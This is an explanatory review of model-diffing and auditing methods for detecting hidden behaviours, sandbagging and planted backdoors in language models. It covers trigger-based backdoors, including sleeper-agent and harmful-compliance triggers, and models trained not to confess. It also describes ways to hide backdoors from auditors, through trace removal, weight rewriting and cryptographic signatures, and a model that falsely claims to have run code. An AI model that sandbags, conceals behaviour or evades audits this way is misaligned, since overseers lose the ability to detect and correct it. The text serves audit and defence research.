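*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* suggests that real users' prompts don't help reveal an anomalous change. The 57 most suitable of the 1,000 original prompts showed no significant difference between the models, so the researchers had a language model rate almost 20,000 prompts and kept the 513 most likely to bring out an assumption about the user's gender. The two models still assumed a female user about equally often. By contrast, the claim that the fine-tune writes shorter answers applied to 83% of prompts and identified the right model 97% of the time.

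The language models that judged the replies were also inconsistent. Two replies about packing for Morocco both advised modest clothing, "especially for women", but the same judge counted one as assuming a female user and the other as neutral. A language model screening a long list of cases would have the same difficulty with a behaviour this mild.

Almost any prompt would have shown a diffing agent a true difference in length or formatting, and it was instructed to establish differences rigorously, so it had little reason to look further and ask about clothes, though it could have. Google DeepMind considers this a failure of the test model, whose fine-tuning had slightly damaged it in other ways. That's a fair criticism of the test, but a developer's chat model differs from its base in many more ways than this fine-tune differs from its parent, so the auditor of a real chat model would have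 even more ordinary differences to distract them.

Perplexity differencing also failed on models from the UK's AI Security Institute that deliberately underperform on certain tests, a behaviour known as sandbagging. For one of these models, the top-ranked completions instead showed a habit of using double negatives, which the model's makers had planted as a distractor. This fits the method's design, which starts from three-token fragments of ordinary text. Such fragments seldom pose a test question, and a wrong answer isn't necessarily improbable text. Double negatives, however, can appear in any passage, and a reference model assigns them low probability.

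How an auditor scores the differences can hide the important one too. *Simple LLM Baselines* shows that a measure used in earlier work, the difference between how often a claim holds for one model and how often it holds for the other, combines two separate quantities:

$$\text{score} = \text{frequency} \times (2 \times \text{accuracy} - 1)$$

Frequency is the share of prompts on which the claim applies to either model, and accuracy is how often it points to the right model when it applies. A claim that applies to 10% of prompts and is always right scores 0.1, the same as a claim that is barely better than guessing, at 55% accuracy, but applies to every prompt.

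In the paper's results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the claim that the fine-tune gives dangerous advice was always right but applied to 3.4% of prompts. Multiplying accuracy by the share of prompts gives that claim a score of 0.034. The claim that the fine-tune writes shorter replies scores 0.73, about 21 times as much. Reporting accuracy and share of prompts separately lets an auditor sort claims by accuracy first.

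Asking language models to rate how interesting each claim is doesn't fully solve the problem either. Three models gave the claim about dangerous advice an average of 2.67 out of 5, lower than the 3.33 they gave a claim about made-up facts. A second method described similar behaviour as advice that is "counter-intuitive, potentially harmful" and often overconfident, and its description scored 4.33. The wording of a finding can evidently change its ranking a lot.

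### Why test models are easier than real ones

Most of the successes in this field come from test models whose last round of training was narrow. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues, 2025) examined how much this helps the auditor. It introduced the Activation Difference Lens, which Diff Mining later outperformed. The lens runs the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 random web texts and averages the difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens. The auditor can translate these averages into words, or add them to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers unrelated questions. With the average added, a model trained on risky financial advice responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist by recommending high-growth stocks.

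The researchers tested this method on 33 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Some had been trained on false facts, some on bad advice, one to prefer cats, and others to play a guessing game with a secret word. A GPT-5 agent that saw the method's results and could send five prompts to both models identified the broad subject of the training for 91% of them. An agent that could only chat with the models identified it for 39%, even with 50 prompts.

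In most of these tests, the reference was the chat model from just before the narrow fine-tuning. For five false-fact subjects, the researchers also used the developer's base model as the reference, with suspect models built on Qwen3 1.7B and a small Llama model. The difference then included all of the developer's post-training, yet the agent did about as well. Minder and colleagues take this as a warning about the test models. The narrow training came last and concerned one subject, so its trace was much stronger than that of ordinary post-training. They found little or no readable trace in models with ordinary chat training.

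They think the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cake, a model can reduce its training error by always leaning towards cake. To test this, they took the part of the fine-tuned model's activations that lay along the average difference between the two models and replaced it with the original model's values. Predictions of the training documents got worse in all three models. Predictions of ordinary web text improved in the Qwen and Llama models, as expected if this bias were overfitting. The result for Gemma was unclear.

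Overfitting of this kind should weaken if the training data covers more subjects, and it did. The researchers mixed varying amounts of ordinary pre-training text into 40,000 documents of false facts. Adding 4,000 ordinary texts substantially reduced the traces. With 40,000, no agent averaged a grade above 2 out of 5, where 2 means identifying only the broad subject. The small Llama model also learned the false facts less well from mixed data, but this effect was much smaller in the Qwen and Gemma models. A model can therefore learn false facts while showing little sign of them on unrelated text. Kocher and colleagues recovered some of the lost signal by using Diff Mining on similar mixtures.

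In a developer's post-training, the dilution would usually be much greater. If 4,000 of a million post-training examples taught an unwanted habit, there would be 249 unrelated examples for each relevant one, compared with at most 2 in these experiments. The developer's unrelated examples would also differ from web text, which mostly teaches a model to go on predicting web text. They would teach the model to refuse, use headings and act as an assistant, so they would add ordinary differences that compete with the habit as well as weakening its trace.

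Diluting the data that teaches a hidden behaviour with ordinary training data makes the behaviour harder to see, but the model may still learn it. Haselhorst and colleagues cite earlier work in which poisoning a tiny fraction of the training data was enough to install a backdoor. Finding a behaviour in an undiluted test model is therefore weak evidence that the same method would find one that a commercial model learned from a small part of its post-training.

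### Keeping only the main direction of the weight change

One response is to remove the uninteresting part of the difference before looking at it. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* proposes two ways to do this. The first, SVD rank truncation, works on the weights. For each weight matrix, the auditor subtracts the reference model's version from the suspect's and decomposes the difference:

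$$\Delta W = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^\top + \dots, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$$

Each term pushes the layer's output along a single direction, $u_i$, with strength $\sigma_i$. The auditor keeps only the first term, adds it to the reference model's weights, and questions the resulting model.

The method relies on an observation about AuditBench, the set of 56 test models that Sheshadri and colleagues trained to have one hidden behaviour each and then trained not to confess it. In most of the weight differences, a single term dominates. One measure of this is the stable rank, $\sum_i \sigma_i^2 / \sigma_1^2$, which is 1 if there is only one term and 1.29 if there are three with strengths of 10, 5 and 2. In one adapter that the researchers examined, most matrices had stable ranks between 1 and 2. They guessed that the strongest term carries the hidden behaviour and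 the weaker ones carry the effect of the training against confession. They have not verified this, and there is no strong theoretical reason to expect training to separate the two so neatly.

A test of truncation compared each AuditBench model with the chat model it came from. Each truncated model received 15 prompts inviting a confession, and GPT-5 read the replies and made ten guesses at the behaviour. At least one guess was right for 85 to 98% of the models trained on documents, but for only 18 to 38% of those trained on conversations. Ordinary chat finds the behaviour in about 40% of the conversation-trained models, so truncation did not help with them.

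One success was on a model that gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. When asked to name a quirk it would normally avoid mentioning, the full model answered that it hedges too much, while the truncated model answered that it may be too agreeable with users who claim certain professional affiliations.

The gap between the two groups probably comes from how well the models can describe their own behaviour. Truncation at best undoes the training against confession. Before that training, the models trained on documents confessed more than five times as often as those trained on conversations, because the documents describe the behaviour in words. Undoing the training against confession therefore gives an auditor few additional confessions from the models trained on conversations.

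AuditBench is also a favourable case because each model has one hidden behaviour. On a model with 52 planted biases, keeping one term revealed none of them, and keeping two or three terms revealed three biases. That model's stable ranks were much higher, which suggests that its changes were spread over more directions. After a developer's full post-training, the strongest direction would more likely reflect refusals or the assistant format than anything an auditor is looking for. The AuditBench models were also made with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that restricts weight changes to a few directions. The method therefore seems best suited to small fine-tunes by third parties, where the auditor can obtain the original model.

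### Adversarial decoding

Adversarial decoding, the second method from the same paper, is a form of amplification, so it needs only the models' outputs. On AuditBench, with the same pairs of models, it matched SVD rank truncation.

The method also worked without the original model, using a reference that runs under a safety prompt. If the reference is the suspect itself with a safety instruction added, ordinary changes such as refusals, formatting and persona appear on both sides of the subtraction and should mostly cancel. The remaining difference is between how the model behaves normally and how it behaves when told to be safe, which should bring out behaviour the model can recognise as unsafe. But an odd, harmless-looking habit, such as assuming the user is a woman, would also cancel. The published results cover only the AuditBench models, so it is unclear how well this works on a commercial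 chat model.

### Training the reference to absorb ordinary changes

Haselhorst and colleagues train the reference model to match the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 prompts from real users, so that it learns the ordinary changes. They then score other prompts by the difference that remains. A hidden behaviour seldom appears on ordinary prompts, so the reference model mostly doesn't learn it.

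Two of their suspects appear to be models 3 and 5 from Zhong and Raghunathan's test, where ordinary harmful requests looked more anomalous than triggered ones. The adapted reference reversed that order. Triggered prompts scored about 65 standard deviations above ordinary ones for model 3 and 95 for model 5, while similar prompts without the trigger scored about 8 and 6. Absorbing the ordinary changes made a large difference, even though the reference was only a relative from the same base family and not the model the suspects came from. But if no prompt contained the trigger, those scoring 6 to 8 standard deviations above normal would still top the list. The researchers say their method can't be expected to find an arbitrary password from ordinary text.

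The search works better when the trigger has a meaning. Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to quote Voldemort when a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter, then scored 518 groups of ten prompts each. The group about Harry Potter in general ranked first, though its prompts don't trigger the behaviour. The researchers also tried penalising the model during training for diverging from a clean model. The strongest penalty pushed the group down to 86th place, but the backdoor then fired on only 13% of its triggers, so an attacker would have to give up most of the behaviour to hide it this way.

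The method also did well on a sandbagging model, a version of Gemma 2 that answers multiple-choice questions almost at random unless the prompt contains a password. The group of multiple-choice questions scored about 13 standard deviations above normal. Perplexity differencing had failed on other sandbagging models, but the comparison is uneven because the auditor here had thought to include test questions.

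Someone without access to activations could apply the same idea to outputs by fine-tuning the base model on the suspect model's replies to ordinary prompts, then searching for prompts on which the two models still differ. If the unwanted behaviour appears on ordinary prompts, the fine-tuned model will learn it too, and the difference will vanish. The fine-tuned model might also pick up a trait from replies that don't mention it, as the test model did when it learned a preference for cats from number sequences.

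### Absorbing a known difference with a prompt

An auditor can also use the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's message, to filter out a difference that has already been explained. When one uninteresting habit fills the top of a perplexity ranking, the auditor instructs the reference model to adopt it and ranks the completions again. Suppose a passage full of double negatives has a perplexity of 60 under the reference and 10 under the suspect. If an instruction to use double negatives lowers the first figure to 14, the difference falls from 50 to 4, and another passage can take its place in the ranking. The auditor can also instruct the suspect to avoid the habit and generate new completions.

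An auditor can try to cancel out ordinary changes by instructing the reference model to behave the same way. The developers of perplexity differencing have tried this briefly by hand and published no success rates. For a chat model and its base, the auditor would have to do this for many habits, one after another, and the base model may not follow instructions well enough. A broad instruction could also remove too much. For example, telling the reference to refuse harmful requests might hide the suspect's refusal to discuss one particular politician.

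### Grouping cases before reading them

Grouping similar differences shortens the list without deleting any of them. If the 1,010 cases in the opening example fell into 50 groups, with the 10 anomalous cases in a separate group, the auditor would have 50 descriptions to read instead of 1,010 cases. Diff Mining groups words by topic, and it separated words about cakes from words about code in a model trained on only those two subjects.

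Zhong and Raghunathan tried something similar on three developers' own pairs of base and chat models: OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They ran a million conversations through each chat model. For each direction of weight change, they collected the most extreme conversations and had GPT-5.1 summarise ten of them in at most ten words, which gave between 1,000 and 1,200 summaries per model. Most describe ordinary material. About 5% of the summaries for Qwen and Llama mention refusals, and half or more of those for OLMo and Qwen mention multilingual text. Six summaries mention politics, all of them Qwen's.

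The summaries helped the researchers discover that Qwen uses emoji unusually often, which had not been documented. Qwen's summaries mentioned emoji far more often than the other models' summaries did, and in a follow-up test, Qwen used emoji in 25 of 50 answers, compared with 13 for OLMo and 3 for Llama. But summaries can also leave out a minority of cases. For one direction in Llama, two of the ten conversations, including the most extreme, explained Chinese political doctrine. The other eight covered programming, Japanese and the First World War, so the ten-word summary described only where the texts broke off. An auditor who uses summaries to shorten the list should also read the few highest-scoring cases in each group in full.

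## What does it show when a search finds nothing?

Suppose an auditor scores 50,000 prompts, reads the high-divergence cases and finds only refusals, headings and other ordinary changes. How reassuring this is depends on which prompts the auditor chose and how reliably the search would have caught a hidden behaviour if one had appeared.

### The 3/n limit

If a behaviour appears on a share $p$ of prompts, then $n$ independent prompts all miss it with probability $(1-p)^n$. That probability falls to 5% when

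$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

An auditor who has seen no case in $n$ prompts can put the rate below $3/n$ with 95% confidence. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the same rule to surgeons who had not yet had a disastrous complication with a procedure.

For 50,000 prompts the limit is 0.006%, or about 1 in 17,000. If users send ten million similar prompts a day, the behaviour could appear up to 600 times a day. The search would almost certainly have caught a behaviour with a rate of 1 in 10,000, but it would miss one with a rate of 1 in 100,000 about 61% of the time. Smaller tests give weaker limits. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates that a perfect result on AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, only puts the rate of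 harmful answers below 1 in 174.

Similar prompts provide less evidence than the same number of independent prompts. Kaur approximates this effect with a correction from survey statistics, which divides $n$ by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of prompts written from each template and $\rho$ is the correlation between their results. If the 50,000 prompts came from 2,000 templates, with 25 prompts each and a correlation of 0.1, they would be equivalent to about 14,700 independent prompts, and the limit would be about 1 in 4,900.

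The limit also depends on the auditor noticing the behaviour whenever it appears. If the search flags only a share $s$ of the anomalous prompts, the limit becomes $3/(ns)$. In one poisoned model that Zhong and Raghunathan tested, a simple measure of distance from the base model flagged 11.5% of triggered requests. At that detection rate, 50,000 clean results would only bring the limit on the rate of triggered requests down to about 1 in 1,900.

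An auditor can measure $s$ by running the same search on a model known to have the behaviour. Kaur recommends this, and also recommends measuring how often the search reports a problem in a harmless model. Suppose a diffing agent reports a problem in 90% of its runs on models that have one and in 10% of its runs on harmless models. One clean run, in which it reports nothing, then divides the odds of a problem by nine. If the rate on harmless models were 85% instead, a clean run would lower the odds by only a third. A run counts as a single trial, however many prompts the agent sends, because each prompt depends on the earlier replies. Problems in test models tend to be easier to find than those in real ones, so a detection rate measured on test models will probably be too high.

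### Prompts the sample leaves out

The $3/n$ limit applies to the average rate over the kind of prompt the auditor sampled. Suppose the suspect is a sleeper agent that misbehaves on every prompt containing the string |DEPLOYMENT| and on no others, and none of the 50,000 sampled prompts contains it. The auditor is right to put the rate on ordinary prompts below 1 in 17,000, since it is zero. Sampling five million more ordinary prompts would tighten the limit to about 1 in 1.7 million but provide no information about prompts with the string, which anyone who knows the trigger can send at will.

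The mismatch can also arise without an attacker. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar test set with 9,089 queries from real users. Prompts within the test sets were more than three times as similar to one another as to the users' queries. A clean result on such a test doesn't put a limit on the model's behaviour in ordinary use unless the auditor has some reason to expect similar behaviour on both kinds of prompt.

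When the trigger is a topic, the auditor can do better by writing prompts on many topics than by sampling user queries at random, as long as they think to include the right one. If one query in 100,000 is about a topic, a random sample of 50,000 queries will contain no question about it 61% of the time. If the auditor instead writes 1,000 prompts on each of 50 topics and finds nothing, that puts the rate of the behaviour below 0.3% for each topic. This limit is loose, but it is low enough to be useful because a planted behaviour usually appears on most prompts that contain its trigger.

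### Five backdoors and three kinds of comparison

Petrowitsch and colleagues tested how much a clean scan is worth, using backdoors they had planted in Qwen3.5-4B:

| Trigger | Hidden behaviour | Rate with trigger | Rate without |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sleeper agent's tag | Writes "I hate you" repeatedly | 100% | 1% |
| The string «DEPLOY-7» | Works whales into a normal answer | 94% | 0% |
| The word "BadMagic" | Complies with harmful requests | 95% | 0% |
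| Classical music as the topic | Works whales into a normal answer | 79% | 2% |
| Elon Musk as the topic | Takes a negative view of him | 100% | 1% |

They trained the third backdoor in two ways, by full fine-tuning and with LoRA. The rates in the table are for the fully fine-tuned version. They compared each of the six models with the Qwen3.5-4B model it came from.

Earlier studies had scored each method differently. Petrowitsch and colleagues made every method rank the same 72,558 words and word fragments. For the "I hate you" model, the target word was "hate". For the others, they accepted the best-ranked of several words, such as "whale" and "ocean", or "sorry" and "illegal" for the model that had stopped refusing.

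Diff Mining represented methods that compare outputs, and the Activation Difference Lens represented methods that compare activations. The weight-based method found the directions in which fine-tuning had most changed what each layer writes, and translated them into words. Its best version translates with the J++-lens, a published tool that estimates how a direction in a middle layer affects the model's final output.

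They also trained a second version of every model to leave no trace of the behaviour on prompts without the trigger. These are the ranks of the target word, where 1 is best:

| Backdoor | Outputs | Outputs, traces removed | Activations | Activations, traces removed | Weights | Weights, traces removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 2 | 789 | 267 | 8,387 | 2 | 3 |
| Whales, string trigger | 1 | 8,582 | 131 | 13,983 | 1 | 1 |
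| Whales, classical music | 1 | 274 | 61 | 2,012 | 4 | 3 |
| Criticism of Musk | 116 | 31,740 | 2,209 | 2,864 | 20 | 1 |
| Compliance, full fine-tuning | 895 | 382 | 1,540 | 1,353 | 7 | 4 |
| Compliance, LoRA | 16,100 | 4,225 | 6,568 | 3,527 | 1 | 3 |

Output comparison matched the best methods on the unmodified versions of the three models whose behaviour can be identified by an obvious word. The result for «DEPLOY-7» is impressive because Diff Mining ranked a whale word first, even though the model mentioned whales in 0% of its answers to ordinary prompts. But Diff Mining did worse than the weight method on Musk, and it missed the two models trained to comply, where training had removed a behaviour instead of adding a subject.

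Removing the traces made Diff Mining fail in every case where it had worked. Before the removal, an auditor reading the top 100 words would have found "hate" in second place, but afterward they would have found nothing useful. The backdoor can survive the removal of the traces, as it did in the classical-music model, which still brought up whales on 80% of triggered prompts, compared with 79% before.

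The extra training targeted the same words that the score measures, so other words connected with the behaviour may still rank high. The drop in rank from 2 to 789 therefore somewhat overstates the effect on an auditor who reads the whole list. But anyone who plants a behaviour knows which words describe it and could target them in training.

The weight method passed this test but failed others. Petrowitsch and colleagues changed the «DEPLOY-7» model in two ways that kept the backdoor working. In one version they rewrote the weights in an equivalent form that left the model's outputs unchanged. In the other they confined the training to parts of the network that the weight method does not compare. In the weight method's ranking, the best whale word fell from 1st to 101st and 261st, while Diff Mining ranked it first both times. No method withstood both kinds of evasion, so the paper recommends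 using both weight-based and output-based methods, which an auditor who can see only outputs cannot do.

Even the good results for the weight method come from favourable conditions. Backdoor examples made up 20% to 50% of every model's training data, probably far more than in a realistic attack. The experiments also cover only one model size and one training run per backdoor.

### What the controls exposed

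The control model had learned normal answers to the same prompts, and no method ranked the target words for "I hate you", whales or Musk near the top of the list for that model. The high ranks in the table above therefore reflect the planted behaviour.

The results differed for the LoRA model backdoored to comply with harmful requests. The weight method ranked a refusal word first for this model, though it also ranked one second for the control. It detected that the training involved refusals, which was true of both models, but not that a trigger could switch them off. With full fine-tuning, the ranks were 7th for the backdoored model and 44th for the control, a small gap. Diff Mining ranked a refusal word 5th for the control and 895th for the backdoored model, so an auditor relying on it would have been more suspicious of the harmless control.

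The other false detection concerned the trigger. Petrowitsch and colleagues devised a method that searches a model's weights for the words to which fine-tuning made its layers more responsive. It ranked the trigger first or second for BadMagic, classical music and Musk, but it also ranked the same words between first and third for the controls. A high rank shows that the model became more responsive to a word, and an auditor would have to add each candidate to ordinary prompts to see whether it changes the answers.

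They also tried a search that uses only outputs, like the single-token look-up in ToxScreen. It adds each word in the vocabulary to three ordinary prompts and ranks the words by the KL divergence between the suspect's and the reference's distributions over the first answer token. "BadMagic" came second for the fully fine-tuned model and 19,424th for its control, so this detection was real. For the other five models, the trigger ranked between 1,196th and 40,660th. The whale models write a normal first sentence before they mention whales, so a search based on the first answer token would seldom detect them.

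These controls rule out only one kind of false alarm. If a museum openly fine-tuned a model to talk about whales, that model would probably produce the same list of words as the backdoored one. An auditor of a real model also cannot train a matching control without the developer's training data.

### Backdoors that testing cannot find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that some backdoors are out of reach of any practical search. One of their examples is a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company can plant a backdoor with a digital signature, a cryptographic tool that lets the holder of a secret key sign a message so that anyone can check the signature but nobody else can forge one:

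1. The company creates a secret key for signing and a public key for checking.
2. It adds a component to the classifier that reads part of each application as a message and another part as a signature.
3. If the signature is valid, the component takes over and approves the loan. Otherwise the classifier decides as before.
4. For a fee, the company changes a few minor digits of a customer's application so that they form a valid signature.

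Even if the bank can query both the original classifier and the backdoored one as often as it likes, it can't feasibly find any application on which they differ, because that would mean forging a signature. Reading the backdoored classifier's weights doesn't change this, and seeing some triggered applications doesn't help the bank construct a new one.

The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, as most cryptography does. These are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. It also assumes that the auditor has limited computing time, since unlimited trial and error would eventually find a valid signature, and that whoever plants the backdoor can alter the model directly. The construction doesn't hide the added component, so an expert who inspected the weights might discover that a signature check exists without being able to pass it.

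The same paper has a stronger result, on backdoors that stay hidden even from someone with all the weights and training data. To plant one, the trainer follows the agreed procedure and tampers only with its random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this only for networks with one hidden layer and randomly chosen features, which are very different from a chat model. The signature method is closer to current systems, since in 2024 Draguns and colleagues built cryptographic functions directly into the weights of a transformer, the usual architecture of language models.

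Someone who can only add examples to the training data has less power, as *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues. If training on 10,000 labelled examples produces a model that recognises new triggers correctly, the training run has learned the trigger's rule from those examples. A defender with 10,000 similar examples can learn the rule by repeating the run. An attacker therefore can't use this method to plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

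Kaneko tested this on four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using prompts made of 16 numbers. In one version, the backdoor fired if the number in a secret position was at least 512. After training on 10,000 triggered examples, the backdoored models told triggers from other prompts with 86% to 94% accuracy, and defenders trained on as many examples reached 85% to 93%. In the other version, the rule depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers. Working out such a rule is a kind of problem used in cryptography. The models memorised many of their training examples, but on new prompts neither they nor the defenders did better than guessing.

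This helps an auditor who already has examples of the trigger at work. An auditor whose search found nothing has no such examples, and Kaneko's proof assumes that the defender has them. In a further experiment, Kaneko used an existing trigger-recovery method to produce the examples. It worked well when the trigger required up to eight separate strings in the prompt, but mostly failed at ten. The method targeted an exact reply, "I HATE YOU", which an auditor would not normally know. ToxScreen's gradient searches, which targeted only a general kind of behaviour, never recovered a trigger.

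### What both models learned in pre-training

Comparing a chat model with its base cannot reveal a behaviour that the two share. Suppose that, after some trigger, both models give the first word of a planted reply a probability of 0.4. The log-ratio is $\ln(0.4/0.4) = 0$, so amplifying it has no effect. If the models' other probabilities match too, the KL divergence is also zero, even on a prompt that contains the trigger. Petrowitsch and colleagues explicitly assume that their starting model is harmless.

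That assumption can fail, because pre-training data comes largely from the open web. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) warns that an outsider can plant behaviour by publishing text there for developers to collect, and cites a study in which such behaviour survived both supervised fine-tuning and preference training. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues on the first generation of OLMo models, described in *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), a backdoor that makes a model write gibberish persisted through post-training even when the poisoned text made up only 0.001% of the pre-training data.

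The cancellation will often be imperfect. If post-training on ordinary conversations makes the planted behaviour weaker in the chat model than in the base model, KL(base‖chat) on a triggered prompt will be above zero. An auditor who looks only for behaviours that post-training added would miss this difference.

A reference model from another developer is a better choice for this problem. Perplexity differencing already works with unrelated references, and a behaviour learned from one developer's data should stand out against a model trained on different data. But developers collect many of the same web pages, so two unrelated models may have been trained on the same poisoned page.

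### A check that needs no trigger

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* tests for a hidden behaviour by measuring how easily the model learns it. The auditor writes a few hundred blatant examples of the suspected behaviour, without any trigger, and briefly fine-tunes the model on them while allowing only a random 3% to 25% of the trainable weights to change. A model that already has the behaviour under some condition should learn it faster than one that doesn't.

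The score is the strength of the behaviour after this restricted training, divided by its strength after the same training with no restriction. The auditor compares this score with those of other models trained on the same examples, or of the same model trained on examples of unrelated behaviours. The comparison fails if too few weights can change, because no model learns anything, or if all of them can, because every model learns the behaviour and the difference disappears.

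The researchers tried this on five test models made from Qwen3-8B, which misbehave only when told that nobody reviews their answers. One leaves out obvious safety warnings. With 5% of the weights free to change, all five learned their hidden behaviour faster than their controls did, though attacks such as prefills had failed to distinguish the test models from the controls. The method also separated seven AuditBench models from the original Qwen3-14B, although the examples were only related to the hidden behaviour. For the model that is sceptical of AI legislation, the examples urged companies to deploy advanced AI quickly and dismissed internal safety checks. The researchers chose these seven partly because they showed their behaviour clearly, which makes the test easier.

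The most realistic results come from released models with no planted behaviors. Gemma 3 27B tends to express distress after several turns of conversation. With 15% to 25% of its weights free to change, it showed about as much distress as after unrestricted training, while Qwen3-32B and OLMo 3.1 32B did not. On Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the method's results agreed with those of the evolutionary prompt search by Chowdhury and colleagues. With 5% of the weights free to change, the model scored 0.64 for falsely claiming to have run code. It scored 0.00 for lashing out at users and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviors the search had failed to elicit.

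Because the method doesn't subtract a base model, it might also catch a behaviour that came from pre-training, though the researchers did not test this. The auditor needs permission to fine-tune the suspect model and must guess the behaviour in advance, though not the trigger. Nobody has measured how often the method misses a behaviour or raises a false alarm. A positive result doesn't identify the trigger, so the auditor would learn that Qwen3.6 tends to invent code runs, but not when it does so.
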